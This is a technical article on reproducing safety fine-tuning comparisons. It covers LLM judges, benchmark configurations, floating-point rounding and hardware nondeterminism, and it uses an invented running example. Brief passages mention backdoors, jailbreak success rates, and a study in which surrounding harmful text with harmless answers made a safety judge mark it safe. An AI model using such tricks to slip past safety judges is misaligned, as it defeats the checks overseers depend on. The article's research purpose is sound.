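# Reproducing safety training results across hardware and software

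## What it means to reproduce a safety training result

Safety fine-tuning is further training of a language model meant to make it refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave more safely. A developer takes a model that already writes fluent text and trains it on examples of good responses to dangerous requests. The training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that its answers become more like the examples. There are many methods, and papers on the subject usually claim that a new one produces a safer model than an existing one. The existing method, or the model it produces, is called the baseline. Reproducing the result means repeating some or all of the work to check whether the claim still holds, and the criteria for that depend on the claim.

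### How a model gets a harmfulness score

Most of these comparisons rest on a harmfulness score, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils, so a lower score is safer. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical procedure, although it studies the opposite problem, how ordinary fine-tuning makes models less safe. Each model received the 440 requests of SORRY-Bench, a public test set with ten requests in each of 44 categories of harm. A judge, in this case a second language model, then labelled each answer as refusing or fulfilling the request. The judge's developers had trained it on 2,640 pairs of requests and answers labelled by human annotators. It agreed with human labels at 81% on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement by chance.

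The evaluation harness is the software that builds the prompts, collects the answers and computes the score. Whoever runs it must first choose the prompt template, the scoring rule, the numerical precision, and the decoding, which is the rule for turning the model's output probabilities into words. A full set of these choices is a configuration. Under some decoding settings, the software draws each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same model gives varying answers to the same request. One of the models that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned received the same request for abuse of Asian students twice, and it produced a scolding of the user one time and xenophobic abuse the other.

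The label is also cruder than the word "harmful" suggests. When asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law, the same model made a weak remark about the economy, and the judge counted it as fulfilling the request. A score of 0.75 therefore means that the judge gave that label to 330 of 440 answers, even if some of them could not have hurt anyone.

### Three standards for a repeat

*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) surveys definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" across the sciences and finds that authors disagree on which term is broader and on how many degrees each has. For a safety comparison, it is easier to ask what has to match than to choose between these definitions.

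In the strictest sense, reproducing a result means matching it bit for bit, so that every weight of the retrained model, or every number in a repeated calculation, is identical to the original. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish this from determinism, which people often confuse with it. A deterministic computation gives the same result each time on the same machine in the same environment. A bitwise reproducible one, in their usage, also gives the same result on different hardware, and a training run can easily be deterministic without being bitwise reproducible. Matching bits matter for claims about a model's history, such as the claim that a released model came only from the published data and recipe. A few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by some trigger, so a retrained model that is only close to the released one cannot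 rule out tampering.

To reproduce a claim about a level, such as "this model fulfils 36% of harmful requests", a repeat has to give the same score within a stated error. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) accepts the "same or adequately similar outcome", which leaves open how similar is adequate. For example, in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, Gundersen, Coakley and colleagues (2022) discuss a published reproduction whose result differed from the original by almost 2 percentage points. They could not tell from the report whether it confirmed the original conclusion.

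Reproducing a claim that one method is safer than another means reaching the same conclusion, which can happen without matching the original scores. Suppose a paper reports 0.40 for the baseline and 0.36 for its own method, and a second group using a stricter judge gets 0.30 and 0.25. The second group has reproduced the conclusion but neither score. The scores can also match while the conclusion changes. If the original error was 0.04 on each score and a repeat with the original judge gives 0.37 and 0.39, both scores lie within the stated error, but their order has reversed.

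Matching every bit does not confirm a comparison between two models either. A group that retrains both models on the same machine with the same seed (the number that starts the random generator) and recovers every bit has also reproduced any effect of chance on the original result. Gundersen and colleagues argue that getting the same outcome every time with a fixed seed does not make a finding robust, and that researchers still have to report how performance varies over several runs.

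Gundersen and colleagues' own scheme uses slightly different categories. In *outcome* reproducibility, every test item gets the same label as before. In *analysis* reproducibility, the labels differ but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion, and in *interpretation* reproducibility, a different analysis supports that conclusion. The last two are both versions of "same conclusion". Checking outcome reproducibility would require a safety paper to publish its individual answers and labels, and they cite a 2018 count in which only 4% of AI studies had shared their outcomes at that level of detail.

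### Why identical code gives different numbers

Computers do most of this arithmetic in floating point, which stores a number as a fixed count of significant digits multiplied by a power of two and rounds anything that doesn't fit. Language models commonly use bfloat16, a 16-bit format from the Google Brain research group. According to *what is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020), the format has 8 bits for the exponent and 8 for the significant digits, one of which is implicit and not stored.

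Eight binary digits can represent every whole number up to 256. Between 256 and 512 they can represent only every second one: 256, 258, 260 and so on. There is no 257. When a sum lands exactly halfway between two neighbours, the usual rule, which Google Cloud documents for conversion to bfloat16 on its TPU chips, is to pick the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero. For 257 that is 256. So the sum 256 + 1 + 1 depends on where the brackets go:

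- (256 + 1) + 1 becomes 256 + 1, which becomes 256.
- 256 + (1 + 1) becomes 256 + 2, which is 258.

The second answer happens to be exact. In a long sum of mixed numbers, no ordering gives an exact result, and each ordering rounds in different places.

Real hardware reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. According to Google Cloud, TPUs multiply in bfloat16 but add the products in a 32-bit format, which has 24 significant binary digits. In 32 bits, the same thing happens with larger numbers, such as 16,777,216 + 1 + 1. Sums of 64-bit numbers are also affected. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) shuffled lists of random 64-bit numbers and added them again. The totals changed by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a hundred numbers and by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³ for a million.

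The order of addition can change even when the code does not, because it depends on the kernels that do the arithmetic. Kernels are small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. They run on accelerators, the chips used to train and run models, such as GPUs and TPUs, which do very many operations in parallel. Every entry in a matrix product is a long sum, often with thousands of terms, and adding them one at a time would leave most of the chip idle, so kernels split the sum. To add 100 numbers, one kernel may form five partial sums of 20 and then combine them, while another forms ten partial sums of ten. Both kernels are correct, but they round differently.

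Users usually don't choose which kernel runs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's matrix library selects among many kernels according to the chip's architecture and the shapes of the matrices. Two generations of GPU may therefore run different kernels. Chips also differ in how they do arithmetic. Some hardware computes a × b + c in one step and rounds once, while other hardware takes two steps and rounds twice. Donaghy and colleagues note that compilers make this choice differently for different hardware.

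Results can vary on a shared server because the number of requests the software processes together changes, and with it the way the kernels split their sums. A kernel that is free of this effect has batch invariance. A popular explanation is that thousands of cores finish in an unpredictable order, so the additions happen in an unpredictable order. This is true of some kernels that use "atomic" additions, which let each core add its part to a shared total as soon as it is ready, but a language model normally needs no atomic additions to generate an answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also reports that multiplying the same two 2,048 by 2,048 bfloat16 matrices a thousand times on a GPU gave the same bits every time, which limits how much parallelism itself can explain.

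Training is different because it includes a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and commonly uses atomic additions. *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the documentation of the widely used training framework PyTorch, lists three fast implementations of the attention operation whose backward pass is nondeterministic by default. A setting makes PyTorch use deterministic versions where they exist, though these are often slower. Even with that setting, PyTorch doesn't guarantee the same results across releases or platforms.

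### Four sources of difference

When a repeat gives a different result from the original, the difference can come from the scoring, rounding while the model generates its answers, the training run, or faulty hardware.

Differences in scoring can change a result even when the models stay the same. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran three open models of similar size through 48 configurations of XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals, and could obtain all six possible rankings by varying only the configuration. Rankings are more stable when the gaps between models are wide. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), using twelve different wordings of the judge's instructions changed the order of the middle models in a group of six, but the safest and least safe models kept their places. That test used one fixed set of answers, so it doesn't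 capture any variation in the models' answers.

Rounding during inference, the stage at which a finished model produces its answers, can change an answer when two possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) have nearly equal scores. The model computes these scores at each step, and a change in the last digits can swap the order of the two tokens. The rest of the answer then builds on a different token, so an answer that was heading for a refusal may end as compliance. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that a fixed seed usually cannot remove this variation on a hosted service, because the seed controls the random draw, not the arithmetic before it. With 440 requests, each answer whose label changes moves the score by about 0.2 percentage points.

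A training run has two sources of variation that are easy to confuse, the seed and the stack. The seed fixes the order of the training data and any random starting values. The stack is the accelerator, driver, numerical libraries, framework and settings used for training. The two interact. Donaghy and colleagues note that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different random sequences from the same seed. Conventional data loaders also change the order of the batches when the number of parallel workers changes. The resulting differences can be large. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the seed, and after four passes through the data the harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. They sampled the answers at random, so part of that range comes from inference.

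Finally, faulty hardware can cause silent data corruption (SDC), a wrong result that raises no error or alarm. A corrupted value can be wrong by any amount, whereas the rounding error in each operation has a known limit.

### The running example

The example used from here on is invented. A paper reports a harmfulness score of 0.75 for standard safety fine-tuning, the baseline, and 0.70 for a new method. The researchers trained each model once and tested both on the same 440 requests. The judge marked 330 of the baseline's answers and 308 of the new model's as harmful help, so the only evidence for the new method is a difference of 22 answers.

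The easiest check before believing this result is to score the two released models again, with a different judge or prompt template, and see whether the new one still does better. Running them on another GPU or under other serving software would show how many of the 22 answers depend on rounding. The larger worry is that each method had a single training run, which neither check addresses. Fraser and colleagues found a 9-point range between seeds, nearly twice the 5-point gap here, though they studied a different kind of fine-tuning on a small model. Retraining both methods with several seeds, and then on different hardware and software, takes far more work than scoring again but addresses that worry directly. A hardware fault could also have affected one of the two runs, and finding it may require recomputing parts of the run.

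The baseline may also have been poorly tuned. Gundersen and colleagues cite several reviews which found that researchers had tuned their own method carefully and the baseline hardly at all. If that happened here, the 22 answers could recur in every repeat and still be weak evidence of which method is safer.

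## Scoring the same models again

The least demanding way to check a safety comparison is to keep both models' weights fixed and repeat only the evaluation. The first step is to obtain the two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and the answers that the original researchers collected from them. The next steps are to score the stored answers again, generate new ones, and finally change the configuration. Each of these lets one more thing vary, so if the published gap disappears, there are fewer possible causes to check.

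### Obtaining the models and the stored answers

A model's name isn't enough to identify it, because developers sometimes replace the files behind a name. Li and colleagues plan to release the exact version of each model, tokenizer and dataset, a checksum for every weights file, the identity of every test item, and the raw text of each answer with the label their software gave it. They intend to include these files with the final version of their study, but their May 2026 preprint doesn't have them yet. They had also planned to test Llama 3.1 8B, but its access restrictions would have made the study harder to repeat, so they used another model instead.

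If a paper releases its weights but not the models' answers, anyone repeating the scoring must first generate new answers. If it releases neither, they have only the scores printed in the paper, and sometimes the paper doesn't print them. To recheck one published comparison, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had to estimate the scores by counting pixels in a chart.

### Scoring the stored answers with another judge

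The original judge should score the stored answers first. In the running example, it should again mark about 330 of the baseline's answers and 308 of the new model's as harmful help. If it doesn't, the judge's version or instructions must have changed, or the original count was wrong. A second judge can then label the same answers, and any change in the scores comes from the judge alone.

Switching to a different judge sometimes changes the scores very little. *Membrane* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, reran all 14,584 stored judge calls behind its main results with a judge from an unrelated model family. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, the two judges agreed on more than 99.6% of the calls for every system. No score moved by more than 0.3 points, and the ranking stayed the same.

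Rankings of many models also tend to stay similar when the scoring method changes. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared a keyword rule with GPT-4o mini on 38,947 answers from 79 models. The two gave different levels of harm, but their rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings. At that level, models ranked close together can still change places, and a model trained with a new method often ranks close to its baseline.

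Two graders can also agree closely overall but differ more on parts of a test. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o marked 417 of about 3,150 answers from a Llama model as unsafe, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 478, a difference of 2 percentage points. For the roughly 315 Korean answers, they marked 34 and 49, a difference of nearly 5 points, which is as large as the whole gap in the running example. GPT-4o also found more unsafe answers in Bengali than in Korean (39 against 34), while Claude Haiku 4.5 found fewer (44 against 49).

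Disagreements are larger in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In these tests, the harmfulness score is usually called the "attack success rate". *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, found that two recent judges differed by about 30% in attack success rate on two of the models it tested. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between judges labelling the same answers, so it reports results from several judges.

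### How judges fail

A judge can miss a harmful answer or label a harmless one harmful. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors for four open judges on 100 answers, half of them harmful according to the majority of three human annotators. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 labelled 93% and 92% of the answers correctly, and the judge from the HarmBench benchmark labelled 83% correctly. ShieldGemma labelled 70% correctly because it missed half of the harmful answers.

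A judge that makes errors like these can still rank two models correctly. Suppose a model fulfils a share *h* of the requests, and the judge misses a share *m* of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. The reported score is then *h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*f*. If *m* and *f* are the same for both models, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *m* − *f*). The HarmBench judge had *m* = 0.12 and *f* = 0.22 in this test, so a true gap of 5 points would shrink to 3.3 but keep its direction. The order would reverse only if the judge were worse than chance or had different error rates on the two models.

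Judges may well make different errors on different models, because style affects their labels. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 100 answers as bullet points, as news and as stories. Human annotators gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels as before. On the stories, however, the HarmBench judge missed 36% of the harmful answers, up from 12%, and WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before but raised more false alarms. Each percentage is based on only 50 answers, so the HarmBench judge went from 6 missed answers to 18.

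Safety fine-tuning changes a model's style as well as its behaviour, so a much smaller effect could explain the gap in the running example. If both models gave 375 harmful answers, a judge that raised no false alarms but missed 12% of the baseline's harmful answers would report 330. If the new method's phrasing led the same judge to miss 18% of that model's harmful answers, it would report about 308, and the judge's errors would account for the whole 22-answer gap.

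Eiras and colleagues also tried to make the judges mislabel harmful answers. They kept the harmful text and added harmless answers before and after it. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original answers, then labelled every harmful answer safe.

### When the judge changes the conclusion

Beyer and colleagues found a published safety comparison whose conclusion depends on who labels the answers. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI paper on a safety training method, compared OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 harmful requests of the StrongREJECT benchmark. An automated judge labelled about 87.5% of o1's answers safe and 78.9% of Claude's. Under a standard test for two proportions, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000 if the models were equally safe. The same paper's human labels gave 92% and 90%,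 and a gap that size would arise by chance 38% of the time. The automated scores were lower than the human ones by 11 points for Claude but by less than 5 for o1. With human labels, o1 still scored higher, but there was little evidence that it was safer on this benchmark. Beyer and colleagues add that the OpenAI paper's wider findings still stand, because they also rest on larger internal tests.

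The same test gives a probability of about 10% for the running example, even if every label is right. However, it treats the two sets of answers as separate samples. Both models answered the same 440 requests, so a paired test, which counts only the requests where their labels differ, would use the data better.

For a wider check, Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks against 25 models and had two common judges, HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's, label all 5,269,564 answers. StrongREJECT's judge uses a stricter definition of a successful jailbreak and gave consistently lower scores. The gap between the judges varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, so switching judges could change a ranking. The gap varied considerably even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B model.

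Changing the judge can reorder two defences if it affects their scores unequally. Suppose a new judge lowers one defended model's score by 5 points and another's by 20, where lower is safer. The second model then overtakes the first if it was less than 15 points behind. Beyer and colleagues warn that this can happen to rankings of defences, although they don't identify a particular pair that swapped. They cite an earlier finding that a judge wrongly flagged more answers as harmful on models defended with "circuit breakers" than on the undefended baselines, which makes the defence look worse than it is. They recommend reporting results under more than one judge and checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence.

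### The coin-flip claim

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches the most negative conclusion about judges, that in tests with attacks they perform on average only slightly better than a coin flip. The researchers gave 100 HarmBench requests to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, once without an attack and once with each of four kinds of attack. StrongREJECT's judge screened all the answers, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful but none of those it had passed as safe.

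Human labellers scored answers from 1 (a plain refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A score of 3, which meant partial help with caveats, or higher counted as harmful. Labellers ignored whether the content was correct, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired labellers for the rest. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

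The paper then tested four other judges on a balanced subset of 2,746 answers, where guessing would score 50%. Their average accuracy is given as 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. The HarmBench judge was right on as few as 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests, so the errors aren't limited to the strange text that attacks sometimes produce.

These figures are lower than the 83% that the same HarmBench judge scored for Eiras and colleagues, and the 82% it scored in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a small comparison with human labels in which another judge, ShieldLM, scored 69%. Most of the difference probably comes from the screening, because plain refusals are easy to label and StrongREJECT's judge had already removed nearly all of them. For example, if a set of 1,000 answers contained 700 refusals that any judge labels correctly and 300 answers that the screening judge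 flagged, a second judge that was right on only 57% of the 300 would still be right on 87% of the whole set.

The coin-flip result therefore describes answers that one judge had already rated harmful, and it is not the error rate on an ordinary test set. It still makes close comparisons less trustworthy. When two models differ by 22 answers out of 440, many of those 22 are probably borderline, and a judge is least reliable on borderline answers.

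The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, so the percentages are evidently swapped. The counts fit the rest of the paper better, since a balanced subset of 2,746 needs 1,373 answers of each kind and the paper says that higher ratings were rarer. If the counts are right, people considered almost four in five of the flagged answers harmless, rather than about one in five.

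False alarms on that scale can reverse a ranking. The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful. One attack, which tries a very large number of variations of a prompt, had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. This ranking compares attacks, and the study didn't test any trained defences.

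Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. On several kinds of request, the four judges were almost unanimous but contradicted the human labels. In the running example, it would be most useful for people to label every request on which the two models got different labels, plus a random sample of the others, without seeing the model names.

### Generating new answers

The next step after fully analyzing the stored answers is to load both checkpoints and generate the answers again with the published configuration. It helps to compare the new labels with the old ones request by request, because the totals can match even when many labels have changed in both directions. Random decoding or a different batch size on the server will normally change some labels.

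Larger shifts often come from the text around the request. Chat models expect each message inside a template of special markers, and different software supplies different versions. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 requests. It succeeded 77% of the time with the template Meta recommends and 85% with the default in the Hugging Face library, though the second setup also filtered the attack's text less strictly. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, lowered the success rate to 47%. In a similar test on Llama 2, not accounting for one invisible white-space token lowered it from 91% to 63%.

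Errors in an evaluation harness can be just as hard to see. Li and colleagues found eight in their own code and reran everything. The worst one cut long prompts from the wrong end, which removed the test question and left the model with only the worked examples. After the repairs, individual scores changed by as much as 51 points. One of the three models gained 3.5 points on average while the other two lost about 1 point or less, so the errors had affected the models unequally. Reading a few complete prompts exactly as the model received them would catch this kind of mistake in minutes.

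### Varying the configuration

Even if the new answers confirm the gap, it may not hold under other reasonable configurations. Li and colleagues offer a way to measure whether it does. They ran three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5) through XSTest. The full study adds four benchmarks: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs for social bias, and ToxiGen for the recognition of implied hate. Each benchmark supplied about 295 test items.

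Li and colleagues varied four choices:

- the prompt template, in four versions from a bare question to an instruction to reason step by step
- the decoding, which was either greedy (always the most probable token) or random at one of two strengths
- the number of worked examples in the prompt, which was 0, 3 or 5
- the scoring path, which was either free-form (the model writes an answer and a rule extracts the label) or likelihood-based (the software compares the probabilities that the model gives to fixed answer options)

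Likelihood scoring involves no random draw, so it needs only one decoding setting. Each benchmark has 36 free-form and 12 likelihood configurations, 48 in total, except CrowS-Pairs, which allows only likelihood scoring and so has 12. Across three models and five benchmarks, this makes 612 scores.

For any two models A and B, let N+ be the number of configurations in which A scores higher, N− the number in which B does, and |C| the total number of configurations. The pairwise-disagreement rate is min(N+, N−)/|C|, which can't exceed 0.5. Suppose A wins 30 of 48 configurations, B wins 15, and 3 are ties. The rate is 15/48, or 0.31, so 31% of the configurations give the opposite result from the majority. If two groups each picked a different configuration at random, they would reach opposite conclusions about which model scores higher about 40% of the time.

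For each benchmark, the table gives the highest rate among the three pairs of models and, in brackets, the number of different orderings of the three models, out of a possible six. The core tier includes only the settings with the best precedent in published practice, so it leaves out the step-by-step template and the stronger random decoding.

| Benchmark | All configurations | Core tier | Free-form only | Likelihood only |
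|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 (5) | 0.407 (4) | 0.361 (4) | 0.000 (1) |
| BBQ | 0.438 (4) | 0.407 (3) | 0.250 (3) | 0.083 (2) |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 (5) | 0.444 (4) | 0.361 (5) | 0.417 (3) |
| XSTest | 0.292 (6) | 0.333 (5) | 0.361 (6) | 0.167 (3) |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 (3) | 0.000 (2) | n/a | 0.250 (3) |

On TruthfulQA and BBQ, part of the disagreement comes from mixing likelihood and free-form scoring. All 12 likelihood configurations of TruthfulQA put the models in the same order, and the rate is highest when an evaluator can also choose the scoring path. On ToxiGen and XSTest, however, free-form scoring alone gives rates at least as high as the full set. Rates on those two benchmarks were also higher in the core tier, which keeps to conventional settings. Those settings did remove one of the six orderings on XSTest, which appears only with the stronger random decoding.

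A high rate can come from small reversals. In the made-up case, B could win its 15 configurations by a single test item each while A wins its 30 by ten points. The rate also doesn't reflect how common each configuration is in practice, and Li and colleagues say their selection isn't a representative sample. The rate is very coarse when there are few configurations; with four, it can only be 0, 0.25 or 0.5. A rate of zero rules out reversals but still allows ties.

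These numbers may not carry over directly to a harmfulness score. None of the five benchmarks measures compliance with harmful requests, and none of the scoring used a language model as judge. The three models also come from different developers, whereas a safety training paper usually compares two versions of the same model, whose scores may change in similar ways under a new template. The size of the effect may also depend on the size of the model. Li and colleagues repeated four of the configurations on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 34-billion-parameter Yi model. The spread of scores on XSTest fell from 35 points to 7 for Qwen and from 14 to 2 for Yi, but the spread on TruthfulQA grew for both.

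The method carries over easily to the running example, where three prompt templates, two decoding settings and two judges would make 12 configurations. Both judges can label the same answers, so the two models need to produce only 5,280 answers between them. Researchers should report the gap in each configuration as well as the count of wins. They should also fix the list of configurations before looking at any scores, as Li and colleagues did, because anyone who picks configurations afterwards can often pick ones that make a particular model win.

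### Changing the evaluation package or the precision

Many groups use a ready-made evaluation package instead of writing their own. Li and colleagues ran the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B, in three popular packages with the same nominal settings. On TruthfulQA the model scored 46.0% in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, a spread of 21.7 points. On BBQ, which only two of the packages offered, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect, a gap of 22.7 points.

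Li and colleagues caution that these packages score different things. On TruthfulQA, for instance, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full answers, while Inspect lists the options and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. The packages also wrap the question in different text and may have drawn different sets of 300 items. The gaps therefore can't show which package is right or which difference matters most. Because of these gaps, a list of settings, such as the disclosure card that Li and colleagues propose, also has to name the package and its version. It is also unsafe to run a new method in one package and compare it with a baseline score copied from a paper that used another.

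The last choice is the precision of the weights. Li and colleagues ran their main grid with weights compressed to 4 bits to fit the models on a consumer graphics card. They then repeated 54 of the scores with bfloat16 weights. The median change was 1.7 points, but five scores moved by more than 5 points, and Yi's score on XSTest fell by 20.7 points in one configuration. The order of the three models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons. In the other, Qwen and Yi swapped places on ToxiGen, where the margin between them was small. Someone without enough memory for the original precision can still repeat a comparison with compressed weights if both models are compressed the same way. A 5-point gap like the one in the running example would probably remain after a typical change, but it could disappear if one model's score changed as much as Yi's did.

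## Running the same model on different hardware and serving software

A repeated run with the same weights, prompts, decoding settings and judge can still produce different answers if it uses a different GPU or if the serving software (the program that queues requests and runs the model on them) groups the requests differently. In the running example, these differences would have to change the labels of about 22 of the 440 answers to remove the gap between the two models.

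### How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The model then computes its next scores from the text so far, including that token. A rounding difference usually changes which token is picked only where the top two nearly tie, but one different token can change everything the model writes after it.

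*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) records a case in which two runs of one model wrote identical text up to a certain word. For that word, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The software picked the most probable token both times, so the two answers diverged from there. The probabilities imply that the raw scores of the two words differed by 0.125 in the first run and were almost equal in the second. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the scores lay in that range, a single rounding step could account for the change.

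Setting the temperature to zero doesn't stop rounding errors from changing the output. The software divides every raw score by the temperature *T*, so a token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*). A lower temperature makes the top token more likely. The formula is undefined at zero, so software usually takes the token with the highest score instead, as Hydari and Iqbal explain. This removes the random draw but leaves the rounding errors in the scores, and if those errors make the top two tokens change places, the software picks the other one.

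Near-ties between the top two tokens are rare at any one step, but a whole answer often contains some. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* measured the top token's lead, its raw score minus the runner-up's, at 2.6 million steps. The median lead was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but about 1% of steps had a lead below 0.1, which makes the top token less than about 10% more likely than the runner-up. In bfloat16, switching to another type of NVIDIA GPU changed the lead by a median of 0.063.

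These figures allow a rough estimate of how often answers change. When *x* is below about 0.1, the top token's lead over the runner-up is smaller than *x* at roughly *ρx* of steps, where *ρ* was between 0.06 and 0.17. If new hardware shifts the lead by Δ, the token flips only when the shift is towards the runner-up and larger than the lead. About half of shifts are towards the runner-up, so the chance of a flip at one step is *p* = ½*ρ*|Δ|, and the chance of at least one flip in an answer of *L* tokens is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

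With *ρ* = 0.1 and |Δ| = 0.063, *p* is about 0.3%. A 20-token refusal would have a 6% chance of changing somewhere, a 200-token answer a 47% chance, and a 1,000-token answer a 96% chance. These chances may be somewhat high, because the paper's version of this calculation, which uses the full distributions, gave a median estimate 1.5 times the measured rate. Many of the changes are also harmless, since an answer with "that" instead of "the" usually keeps its label.

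### How much scores vary between settings

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, set to always output the most probable next token. They used 12 combinations of GPU type (NVIDIA L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests). They ran every combination in bfloat16, float16 and float32. The first two are 16-bit formats with 8 and 11 significant binary digits, and float32 is a 32-bit format. Two of the models, both from DeepSeek, were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

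The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition math problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Test and precision | Llama 3.1 8B (chat) | Qwen 2.5 7B (chat) | DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B (reasoning) | DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, bfloat16 | 1.92 | 1.71 | 4.60 | 9.15 |
| AIME'24, float16 | 1.30 | 0 | 6.00 | 5.74 |
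| AIME'24, float32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500, bfloat16 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| MATH500, float16 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 1.12 |
| MATH500, float32 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The paper's abstract reports differences of up to 9% in accuracy and up to 9,000 tokens in answer length. Both figures are standard deviations, so the full ranges were wider. For 12 values to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the highest and lowest must be at least 17 points apart.

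AIME'24 is so short that one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. MATH500 is closer in size to a safety test with 440 requests, and there the two ordinary chat models' accuracy varied by less than 1 point. If a harmfulness score varied as much, the standard deviation would be about 4 of the 440 answers. The models' text changed far more than their scores did. In bfloat16, the text of 90% of the Qwen chat model's answers and 78% of the Llama model's differed between at least two of the settings.

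Float32 removed nearly all of the variation but took about twice the memory and time of bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues recommend it for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero. Otherwise, they recommend drawing several random answers to each question and reporting the mean with error bars. Averaging also reduces the hardware's effect. For the less stable reasoning model on AIME'24 in bfloat16, the standard deviation across settings fell from 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem to 0.4 with 64.

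Selecting float32 may not be enough, because recent NVIDIA GPUs often carry out float32 multiplications in TF32, a format that rounds the inputs to about the precision of float16. PyTorch has a switch to turn this off, but *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* found that it had no effect on kernels written in Triton, a common language for GPU programs.

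### Other accelerators

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities instead of finished text. The researchers ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. Each run used a single device and bfloat16. They ran each test question 50 times, filling the rest of the batch with randomly chosen questions. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably. The amount of variation was almost the same on all four accelerators.

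The conversion from scores to probabilities explains this pattern. If there are only two candidate tokens and one scores *d* higher than the other, its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Raising *d* by 0.1 moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.525, but it moves 0.99 only to 0.991. A model that puts nearly all the probability on one token at each step therefore gives more stable answers than one that often splits it between several, even when the rounding errors are equally large.

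Fu and colleagues measured how much each accelerator's results varied between runs. They didn't test whether two accelerators agreed, so the Ascend result doesn't mean that Huawei's chip and an NVIDIA GPU give the same answers. It does suggest that switching brands won't remove the variation between runs. Thinking Machines reached a similar conclusion about CPUs and TPUs, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

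It's less clear whether small or large batches give more consistent results. Fu and colleagues found that probabilities varied more in larger batches when they kept the GPU fixed and changed the other requests in the batch. Yuan and colleagues compared GPU types and counts at each batch size and found that probabilities varied more in smaller batches. Neither result supports a general rule about which batch size to use.

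### Batch invariance and its cost

Serving software processes requests in batches to keep the GPU busy, and on a shared server the batch can change from one token to the next as requests arrive and finish. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) names varying batch size as the largest source of nondeterminism in inference, because batch size changes how ordinary kernels split their sums.

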